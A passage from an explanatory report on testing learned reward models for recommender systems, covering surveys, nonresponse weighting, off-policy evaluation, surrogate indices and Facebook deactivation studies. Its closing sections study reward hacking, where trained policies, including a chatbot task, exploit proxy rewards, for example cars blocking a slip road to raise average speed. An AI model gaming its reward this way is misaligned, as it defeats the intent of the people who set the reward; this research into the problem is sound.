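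Agreement between a survey and a model does more harm when engineers use it to choose either one. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. Choosing questions this way removes some of the disagreements that might have revealed a fault in those measures.

TikTok's test of its satisfaction model has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could rank videos correctly for each user, but they rarely had several survey answers from the same person, so they tested whether it ranked other videos below those the user had liked, shared or saved. If the model learned that Ana regrets the gossip she shares, it would score worse on this test.

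Behaviour can also be ambiguous. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Researchers usually treat more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a good sign. After an AI summary, a visit that long could mean that the summary left the question unanswered or made the reader curious about something else. Wang and colleagues collected satisfaction scores for 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine and asked people who were satisfied or dissatisfied why. A video platform could also ask for reasons when answers and behaviour disagree, which would let Ana explain that she closed the app to do her exercises.

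### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets from both feeds mixed together in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

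Overall, the algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's advantage in engagement is much larger. In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

The answers to this question could contradict engagement, because it wasn't chosen to match existing measures, as a platform's question might be. The researchers had registered the comparison as an open question before they collected the data. The result shows that asking people can reveal something that their engagement doesn't. It doesn't show which of the two is closer to what they would want on reflection, since participants may have given answers they thought sounded respectable.

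The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted among the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile tweet, they greatly reduced these attacks without giving people more tweets from their own side.

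Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect won't remove this preference, and a reward model that perfectly recovers their stated preferences will reproduce it.

The participants were crowd workers willing to install a browser extension. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Judging about 20 tweets in a row may have tired them, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

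### Correcting for people who don't answer

When fewer than 2% of people answer a question, those who do may differ from those who don't. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which multiplies each answer by one divided by the probability that the person would answer. Suppose a platform shows its survey to two kinds of user:

| | Surveys shown | Response rate | Truly satisfied | Answers | "Satisfied" answers |
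|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 10,000 | 4% | 80% | 400 | 320 |
| Reluctant users | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 100 | 50 |

Of the 500 answers, 370 (74%) are "satisfied", but the true figure for all users is 65%. The correction counts each keen user's answer 25 times and each reluctant user's answer 100 times. That gives 8,000 satisfied keen users and 5,000 satisfied reluctant users, for a total of 13,000 out of 20,000, or 65%.

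This works only if the people who answer are typical of others with the same predicted response rate. Suppose instead that reluctant users answer 1.5% of the time when they are dissatisfied and 0.5% when they are satisfied. They still give 100 answers, but only 25 are "satisfied". Their overall response rate is still 1%, so the weights stay the same and the corrected figure falls to 52.5%. The platform can't detect this error from the answers alone. It would have to persuade some of the people who ignored the survey to answer it, and compare their answers with the original ones.

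Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, used this kind of weighting at Google and reported higher satisfaction in live experiments. Yu and colleagues did the same at TikTok, with a separate model that predicts who will submit a survey. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, the AUC for satisfaction rose from 0.71 to 0.855. This test could include only people who had answered, so it shows that the model works better for reluctant users who sometimes respond, but not whether it works better for those who never do.

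Bakhshi and colleagues weighted survey responses so that the people who answered resembled those who didn't in age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. The two groups could still differ in satisfaction, because the platform can't observe it and so can't balance it directly.

Random assignment in a live experiment doesn't solve the problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that the change under test can affect who answers. If a new feed annoys some people into leaving before the survey appears, the share of satisfied answers may rise even though nobody is happier. This could affect the live results from Meta and Kuaishou, neither of which mentions correcting those results for it. The 2019 paper proposes ways to adjust for differences in who responds and finds that more complicated methods don't necessarily beat simple ones.

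Yu and colleagues corrected the result of a live experiment using a model of who answers the survey. The share of answers complaining of sexual content fell by 1.44% without the correction and by 3.9% with it, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on that model.

They also note that some people may answer at random. If one in five answers is a random yes or no, with equal odds, a video that satisfies 90% of people will appear to satisfy 82%, and one that satisfies 10% will appear to satisfy 18%. The videos still rank in the same order as long as random answers are equally common for both. The order may change if people answer carelessly about funny clips but think before they rate a lecture.

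### Wording

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people give different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". They also heard that answers on five-point scales tend to be 4 or 5, so the scale can't separate a decent video from a wonderful one. YouTube has responded with options that run from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". The wording therefore affects how far apart the rewards for two items are, and sometimes which is higher.

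Wording also determines whether a survey can address the added constant, the problem that comparisons between segments of equal length can't show whether filler is worth watching at all. A question about interests has no natural zero, so Ana can say that a filler video matches her interests "a moderate amount" and still wish she had put her phone down. "Worth your time" comes closer because it prompts her to consider what else she could have done. But Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a low bar, and each of ten short videos might seem worth her time even if the hour she spent on them all did not.

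Even with a well-worded question, an individual answer is hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise in the answers, so the predictions may match a user's average opinion better than they match individual answers.

### Momentary and considered judgements

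Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of viewing, so Ana might see it before the first exercise in the six-minute knee video. People who skip a video sooner can be asked only if they have seen half of it. Meta's Retentive Relevance survey could follow any video, including ones users skipped, but it also appeared right after the recommendation. This timing is ideal for measuring an immediate experience, but it is too early to measure whether the exercises helped.

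Asking users later brings their answers closer to a considered judgement but makes the answers harder to link to a particular video. Some platforms ask about a whole session when the next one begins. This gives people time to reflect, but users unhappy enough to leave for good never see the question.

Broader questions, such as how satisfied people are with the service or with their lives, are even harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually shift well-being and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual significance level, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed. It had begun withholding the change from some of them six months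 earlier, and it found no difference in general well-being between the two groups.

Repeated surveys offer a compromise. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with three feeds and weekly surveys of participants. A feed that made extreme users less prominent reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But volunteers may not keep answering. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a research news service whose unpaid readers rarely completed its weekly surveys, even though the team tried to keep them short. The team is considering incentives, which would increase responses but might also change who responds.

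A few hundred considered answers are too few to train a reward model but could be enough to check one. A platform could show Ana some videos she watched three months ago, ask which she is glad to have seen, and compare her choices with the scores the model gave them at the time. The sample should include videos where the model and her behaviour disagreed, since these would show whether the survey had corrected anything. Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou do not report such a test.

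## Can logs and live experiments test for long-term utility?

Platforms have few thoughtful survey answers, but they log every reaction and constantly run live experiments. In a live experiment, also called an A/B test, engineers give randomly chosen users a new version of the service and compare them with users who keep the old one. Services with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms.

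Engineers can use logs to estimate how users would react to a new policy before running it, and live experiments to measure what happens when it runs. Neither method records long-term utility directly, so the question is how closely each can approximate it.

### What the logs leave out

A log contains Ana's reactions only to the videos the app showed her. If the old recommender never showed her a knee video, the log has no direct evidence of how she would react to one. The reactions it does contain are also a biased sample, because the recommender chose who saw each video. Suppose it shows exercise videos only to people who have searched for injuries, and 60% of them watch to the end. If only 10% of other users would finish, an engineer who expected 60% from everyone would be badly wrong.

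The recommender then trains on users' reactions to its own choices. Chaney and colleagues simulated this and found that repeated training made users' behaviour more alike without making users better off. They also warn that tests on logged data favour recommenders that resemble the one that collected the data.

One popular test has this fault by design. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, found 24 conference papers that used logged data to test recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. In 22 of them, the test was whether the recommender ranked the next item the user chose highly. A new recommender that would have shown Ana something better scores lower than one that copies the old recommender. The test also ignores how one recommendation changes her response to later ones, and accounting for that effect is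 the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

Like accuracy on logged comparisons, it can miss a disastrous policy. A recommender that ranks Ana's choice second out of 10,000 videos gets an excellent score. But once it goes live, it shows her only the top-ranked video, whose value it may have greatly overestimated.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from logs collected under an old one. Let β(a|s) be the probability that the old policy shows video a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new policy does. Importance sampling gives each logged outcome the weight w = π(a|s) / β(a|s). The old policy's probabilities then cancel:

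Σ β(a|s) × [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × outcome(a) = Σ π(a|s) × outcome(a)

The right-hand side is the average outcome under the new policy. Suppose a log has 100 one-video sessions from users like Ana, and engineers score each session by its engagement level.

| Video | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Sessions in the log | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 90 | 1 |
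| Knee video | 10% | 80% | 8 | 10 | 3 |

The average level in the log is 1.2. With the weights, the estimate for the new policy is (90 × 0.22 × 1 + 10 × 8 × 3) / 100 = 2.6, which matches the policy's true average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6.

However, this estimate depends heavily on ten sessions. If the log happened to contain only five knee sessions and 95 football sessions, the estimate would drop to 1.4. Normalising makes it more stable by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which gives 2.3. Capping replaces any weight above a limit c with c, so that no single session can dominate. Normalised capped importance sampling does both:

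score = Σ min(wᵢ, c) × outcomeᵢ / Σ min(wᵢ, c)

Capping pulls the estimate towards the old policy. With the original ten knee sessions, a cap of 4 lowers the score from 2.6 to 2.3. The formula that Xue and colleagues printed for PrefRec's scores uses the new policy's probability as the weight, without dividing it by the old policy's probability or capping it. In this example, that formula would give 1.6.

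Weighting can't make up for sessions that never happened. If the old policy had never shown the knee video, the normalised score would be 1, the average for football clips, and the engineers couldn't tell from that score that they had no data on most of the new policy's choices.

### Why long sequences are harder

The weight of a whole session is the product of the weights of its recommendations. Suppose the old policy chooses between two videos with equal probability, while the new one chooses the first video 80% of the time. Each recommendation then multiplies the session's weight by 1.6 or 0.4. After a few dozen recommendations, a handful of sessions have enormous weights and the rest barely affect the estimate.

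Dividing the number of sessions in a log by their average squared weight gives roughly the number of equally weighted sessions the log is equivalent to. In this example, 100,000 sessions of four recommendations are equivalent to about 29,000. With 20 recommendations each, they are equivalent to about 210, and with 100 recommendations each, to less than one. More generally, Deffayet and colleagues write that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

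Engineers can avoid this by weighting each short session separately, as the PrefRec test did. But the estimate then omits how the new policy would change the user's state at the start of each session. If a new policy would gradually bore Ana over a month, engineers couldn't detect this from the log, because she spent the weeks before each logged session under the old policy. The method is therefore less reliable over the long periods on which long-term utility depends.

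Deffayet and colleagues list two further weaknesses. If the platform didn't record the old policy's probabilities, engineers have to estimate them, and errors in these estimates make the weights wrong too. Training and evaluation can also share the same errors. In the extreme case, engineers train a policy to maximise a weighted score and then evaluate it with the same weights, so it looks optimal however bad it is. Deffayet and colleagues suggest reporting performance separately for choices that the old policy also made reasonably often, since there is enough data to estimate it for those.

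### Random videos and a nearly full table

Two public datasets from short-video services fill some of these gaps. KuaiRand contains reactions to videos that its creators inserted at random into users' ordinary feeds. The old recommender did not choose these videos, so people who received the knee video this way are a fair sample of all the users in the experiment. This removes the error in the earlier example, where only people with injuries had seen the video.

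The random data are still sparse, covering only 0.57% of the possible pairs of 27,285 users and 7,583 videos, or about 43 videos per user. They also measure the reaction to one unusual video in an otherwise normal feed, and someone who enjoys a single random knee video might not enjoy a feed full of them.

The KuaiRec dataset includes a table that records reactions for 99.6% of all pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Researchers can look up how a user reacted to almost any video in the table that a new policy might choose, without using weights. The dataset also includes ordinary logs, which cover 16% of the pairs among 7,176 users and 10,728 videos. Researchers can therefore fit a reward model to the logs and check it against the table.

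Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *ROLeR*. The reward was how long a user watched a video, adjusted for the video's length. Earlier methods had trained a neural network to predict the missing rewards. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared the predictions of one leading method, DORL, with the table and found large errors. They replaced each prediction with the average reward from the most similar users in the logs, and reduced this average when those users were less similar. If the users most similar to Ana had an average reward of 2 for the knee video and their average distance from her was 0.1, her estimated reward would be 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8.

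These estimates were closer to the table's values at every level of reward. The researchers then trained policies on the different rewards and used the table to score each policy.

| Reward used in training | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's predictions (DORL) | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 |
| Similar users' reactions (ROLeR) | 1.23 | 27.0 | 33.2 |
| True rewards from the table | 1.56 | 23.6 | 36.7 |

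The policy trained on ROLeR's estimates earned 90% as much as the one trained on the true rewards. Some of its lead over DORL came from other changes, such as a better way of summarising the user's recent history. With these changes, DORL's total rose to 24.4, so the better estimates and the allowance for uncertainty account for most of the difference.

This is much stronger evidence of recovery than PrefRec's scores, because Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared the learned reward with real reactions and trained a policy on the true reward. They fitted their rewards to viewing times, but researchers could run the same check on a reward model fitted to comparisons.

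The test has limits too. The reactions to individual videos are real, but the sessions are simulated. A simulated user leaves after 30 videos, or earlier if the recommender repeats a category within four videos. The table has one reaction for each user-video pair, so Ana's response to the knee video is the same whether it comes first or after 20 other exercise videos. The logs are also unusually dense, which makes it easier to find similar users who have seen the same video.

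Zhang, Qiu and colleagues ran the test on three other datasets, including KuaiRand, and ROLeR again came closer than DORL to the policy trained on the test rewards. But those test sets are missing many users' reactions, so the researchers filled the gaps with another model's predictions. As with simulators fitted to logs, success there partly shows that two models make similar predictions.

Even a perfect match on KuaiRec would show only that the reward model had recovered viewing time, because the dataset doesn't record outcomes such as whether Ana's knee improved.

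### Predicting a long-term effect from a short experiment

Live experiments remove much of the guesswork about how users would react to a new policy, but most last two weeks or less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate a long-term effect without waiting for it. Researchers first use past data to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones:

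index = expected long-term outcome, given the short-term outcomes and the person's background

They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index of people who got the change minus the average for people who didn't.

Suppose that in past data, each extra day of use in the first two weeks goes with 3 extra days of use over the next three months, and each saved video goes with 0.2 extra days. A new feed raises use in the first two weeks by 0.1 days per person and saved videos by 0.5 per person. The predicted long-term effect is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 extra days of use per person.

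The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** people who got the change are comparable with people who didn't, after researchers allow for differences in background. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term outcomes carry the whole effect of the change. Among people with the same background and the same short-term outcomes, those who got the change do no better or worse later than those who didn't.
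- **Comparability:** the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the past data and in the new experiment.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose the new feed increased use with clickbait that slowly makes people distrust the app. If this distrust doesn't affect use and saves in the first two weeks, the index still predicts 0.4 extra days, even if the true effect is negative. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that effects which bypass the short-term measures are common in practice.

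Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications in the data the method uses. The new experiment records who got the change but not the long-term outcome, while the past data record the long-term outcome but not who got the change. Checking surrogacy therefore requires at least one long experiment.

Athey and colleagues ran such a check on data from a job-training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. They withheld the long-term results from Riverside and built an index from the other three sites, without using the record of who had received training. With the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the actual long-term effect on employment in Riverside, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of a direct measurement. Because an index that works for job training may not work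 for other interventions, they propose building a library of indices that have passed this kind of test.

Recommenders add two difficulties. First, a new ranking system usually stays in place, so it keeps affecting users after the short-term measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this violates the usual surrogacy assumption. Second, past data is confounded. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily both this week and next year, and a regression will wrongly attribute part of that pattern to this week's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this inflates estimates of long-term effects. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

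### The test at Netflix

One of the largest published tests of the method comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past experiments on personalisation algorithms, which together tested 1,098 new versions. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days alone. They then judged whether each version had a significant positive, significant negative or no significant effect, and compared the verdicts based on the predictions with those based on the full 63 days.

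They report that the verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. This overstates the index's predictive value, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, so the two sets of verdicts must have differed in at least 7.5% of cases, not the 5% that the reported agreement implies.

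Of every 100 versions that Netflix would have launched using the 63-day results, it would have launched 65 using the index. Using the index, it would also have launched about 17 versions that the 63-day results didn't support, though none of those had a significant negative effect at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that stopping experiments early may be worthwhile even though it misses some successes. A company that stops after two weeks can run up to four times as many experiments, and would need only about 53% more to find the same number of successes. This assumes its engineers have enough good ideas left to test.

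This was a fairly easy test of the index. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so any chance difference between the groups in those days affects both results. The test was also short. The workshop's participants estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, it would reach about 28% of it after 14 days and 77% after 63.

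### When the effect changes direction

Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the long-term metric itself. But they named content quality as an exception, and a reward model for long-term utility should capture quality.

Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Most of the impact came from removing the measures of clickbait and of pages that exist to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active on most metrics and saw about 0.4% more content. After two years, they were less active than other users. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant. They spent less time on the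 service at first, but after a year they spent more time on it than the comparison group.

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed the same pattern over three months. Such cases may be over-represented because they are interesting enough to publish. But companies also tend to stop experiments with bad early results, so they may miss some changes that would have improved results later.

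### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies that have run many experiments can look for short-term metrics that have predicted long-term effects. Engineers at Netflix used 123 tests to compare a new proxy with the old one, estimating how much the main metric would have gained if each had been used to decide launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the new proxy did better, and that Netflix adopted it and has since calculated it for 257 tests.

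A sensitive proxy can be more useful than the real target when the target is noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied a Netflix programme that aims to increase plays. Clicks are less valuable to the programme, but effects on them are much easier to detect. About 60% of the tested versions had a significant effect on clicks, while only about 25% had one on plays. Chou proposes deciding which versions to launch using a weighted average of the two effects, with weights that depend on the size of the experiment.

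| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

With more users, the company can measure plays well enough to rely on them. In Chou's simulations, a company that relied only on the proxy made more false launches as its experiments grew. A large enough experiment can detect a tiny rise in clicks, even one that doesn't increase plays.

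Past experiments can also mislead. If one group has keener users by chance, it will have more clicks and more plays, so the two effects will seem linked even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and on plays in the other. Chou did this for the Netflix data, and the relationship between clicks and plays hardly changed.

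*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumptions behind the surrogate index on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationship were linear, the equation that predicts later outcomes from early outcomes would also predict later effects from early effects. The equations for outcomes and effects differed significantly (p = 0.000023), which is evidence against at least one of these assumptions. The paper proposes predicting an experiment's later effect directly from the effects in similar past experiments. This method doesn't require surrogacy, but it does require past experiments that resemble the new one.

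A reward model makes that requirement hard to meet, because it may lead a recommender to do things that no earlier version did. One workshop participant gave a simpler example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but the old relationship with day 60 would no longer hold.

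### Is later use a benefit?

In the studies of online services, the long-term outcomes are plays, retention and other outcomes companies want. Even a perfect surrogate for retention would predict only retention. Researchers could use the same method with a different outcome, such as which videos Ana is glad to have seen three months later. But surrogacy would require the whole effect on that judgement to pass through her short-term behaviour. The knee video fails this condition because its main effect happens off the app.

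Economists have tested the link between use and benefit more directly, by paying people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day on average, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised.

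Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still used the Facebook app over a fifth less than the comparison group.

A retention metric would have counted these people as successes before the experiment, because they kept coming back. Yet they felt slightly better on average when they stopped using Facebook, and chose to use it less once they could return. Habit could explain both results.

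The experiment also produced evidence that people value Facebook. Half of the participants wanted about $100 or more to give it up for four weeks. They may have valued things that a well-being survey misses, such as news and contact with distant friends. But after four weeks away, people asked for less money to stay off longer, which suggests that some had overestimated what they would miss. The most reasonable conclusion is that people benefit from Facebook, but less than their use suggests.

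In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale before the 2020 election. The main groups stayed off either Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the comparison groups stayed off for only the first week.

| Service | Participants | Improvement in emotional state |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 standard deviations |
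| Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 standard deviations |

The measure combined happiness, anxiety and depression. The improvements were small, and smaller than those found in 2018, but the comparison groups had also taken a week's break.

These experiments come closer to measuring users' welfare than any measure of use does, but they are a crude test of a recommender. Deactivation removes messages, groups and adverts as well as recommended posts, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from ranking. The participants were willing to leave for the money on offer and knew which group they were in, and both experiments took place just before an election. An average can also hide people like Ana, for whom one video may have been worth more than everything else on the app. The experiments also relied on feelings reported over six weeks rather than considered judgements a year later.

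### From use to welfare

Each kind of evidence can support a different claim about a recommender trained on a learned reward.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted logs | Reactions to a new policy over a few recommendations | The old policy sometimes made the same choices |
| Randomly inserted videos | Reactions to single videos | The rest of the feed stays the same |
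| Nearly full table of reactions | Reactions to any video in the table | Earlier videos don't change the reaction |
| Short experiment with a surrogate index | Later use | Short-term outcomes carry the whole effect |
| Long experiment | Later use | The two versions stay separate for months |
| Deactivation experiment | Reported well-being with and without the whole service | Being away doesn't change how people answer |

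A platform could measure welfare more directly by asking users about their well-being in an ordinary live experiment that compares two recommenders. The deactivation results suggest how large the experiment would need to be. If leaving Facebook altogether improves people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, a better ranking system might improve it by half as much, or 0.03. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 17,400 answers in each group. If the improvement were only a tenth of the effect of leaving, it would need about 436,000 in each group.

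A test with five million users in each group, the typical size in Chou's data, would produce 100,000 answers per group if 2% of users responded. That would be enough to detect the larger improvement but not the smaller one, and only if the new recommender didn't change who answered. The result could show whether the new recommender was better for people on average, but not whether the reward model had scored the knee video correctly.

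## What happens when a recommender is trained to maximise the learned reward?

Engineers can check a reward model only on past recommendations. Training then pushes a new policy towards whatever the model scores highest, which may be something the old policy rarely or never showed. A reward model that closely matched the true reward on logged recommendations may not match it on these new ones.

### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

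This can happen even if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 familiar videos, which the old recommender showed often, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. In both groups, true rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is the true reward plus a random error, whose standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar videos and 2 for unfamiliar ones. If everything follows a bell curve, the two groups compare like this:

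| | Familiar videos | Unfamiliar videos |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between learned and true reward | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Typical highest learned reward | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Expected true reward of that video | 3.4 | 1.7 |

A test on the old logs would cover mostly familiar videos, so engineers would find a correlation close to 0.89. But a recommender that always shows the video with the highest learned reward will almost certainly pick an unfamiliar one. Most of that video's score will be error, and it will be worth half as much as the top familiar video.

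This recommender still does better than one that picks at random. The damage can be much greater when the errors follow a pattern, because training can then lead the recommender to repeat the same mistake.

### What counts as reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually means that a policy does well on the reward it was trained on but badly on the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to an existing "base" policy. A learned or hand-written reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the steps that the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

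The first condition excludes rewards that nobody would have reason to use, such as the negative of the true reward. The second sets a threshold, so a policy does not count as reward hacking just because a better one is possible.

Suppose an existing feed consists of 50% filler, 49% good videos and 1% clickbait. Filler is worth 0 and a good video 1, and the reward model gets both right. Clickbait is worth −1, but the reward model gives it 2. On this feed, the true and learned rewards have a correlation of 0.83. A policy trained only on the learned reward shows nothing but clickbait, and the average true reward falls from 0.48 to −1.

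Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy. Each step has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's steps, minus 1. In the example, showing only clickbait makes clickbait 100 times as common, so χ² is 99.

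The formula suggests maximising the learned return minus a penalty of σ̂ × √(1 − r²) × √χ².

| Feed | Learned reward | True reward | Learned reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing feed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Only clickbait | 2 | −1 | −0.85 |
| Only good videos | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 94% good videos, 6% clickbait | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The last feed has the highest penalised score. It contains more clickbait than the existing feed because the reward model is still wrong about clickbait, but the penalty keeps the increase small, and the user is much better off.

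Engineers who train language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' choices in each state instead. This penalty has two weaknesses. It grows slowly, so a choice that becomes 100 times as common adds 4.6 to the KL average, compared with 99 for χ². It also compares choices rather than the states they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision eventually left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A feed with slightly more gossip in each session could gradually change Ana's viewing history in the same way.

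Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on five tasks, none of them a recommender. In the traffic task, self-driving cars were supposed to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked a slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting to join never moved. The table gives true rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on states and choices | Trained on true reward |
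|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, all five policies hacked their rewards. The χ² penalty prevented this every time. But the table shows results for the penalty strength that worked best under the true reward, which a platform couldn't observe. The theoretical strength depends on r, which a platform doesn't know either.

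### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Reward models often make systematic errors because an irrelevant feature happened to correlate with the labellers' choices. Suppose most of the good exercise videos in the comparisons had piano music. A reward model could predict the labels from the exercises or from the piano. If it relied partly on the piano, a policy could raise its score by showing Ana piano recitals.

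In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons labelled using a known reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
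|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the failures came from the rewards rather than the optimiser. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, and the trained robot carried it past the mouth and behind the person's head.

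In the reaching task, the arm had moved fast slightly more often in good examples, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. Removing inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model had misused an input it needed.

Missing inputs also reduced performance. When the feeding robot's reward model couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information missing. Similarly, a recommender may be able to choose good exercise videos for Ana without observing whether she does the exercises, but a reward model without that information learns to reward something else.

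Labelling mistakes can in theory help to determine a reward, but with Tien and colleagues' limited data, Bradley–Terry noise in the labels also led to far worse policies, even though accuracy on new comparisons was at least as high. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward in EPIC distance on the training steps, but further from it on the steps the trained policies took.

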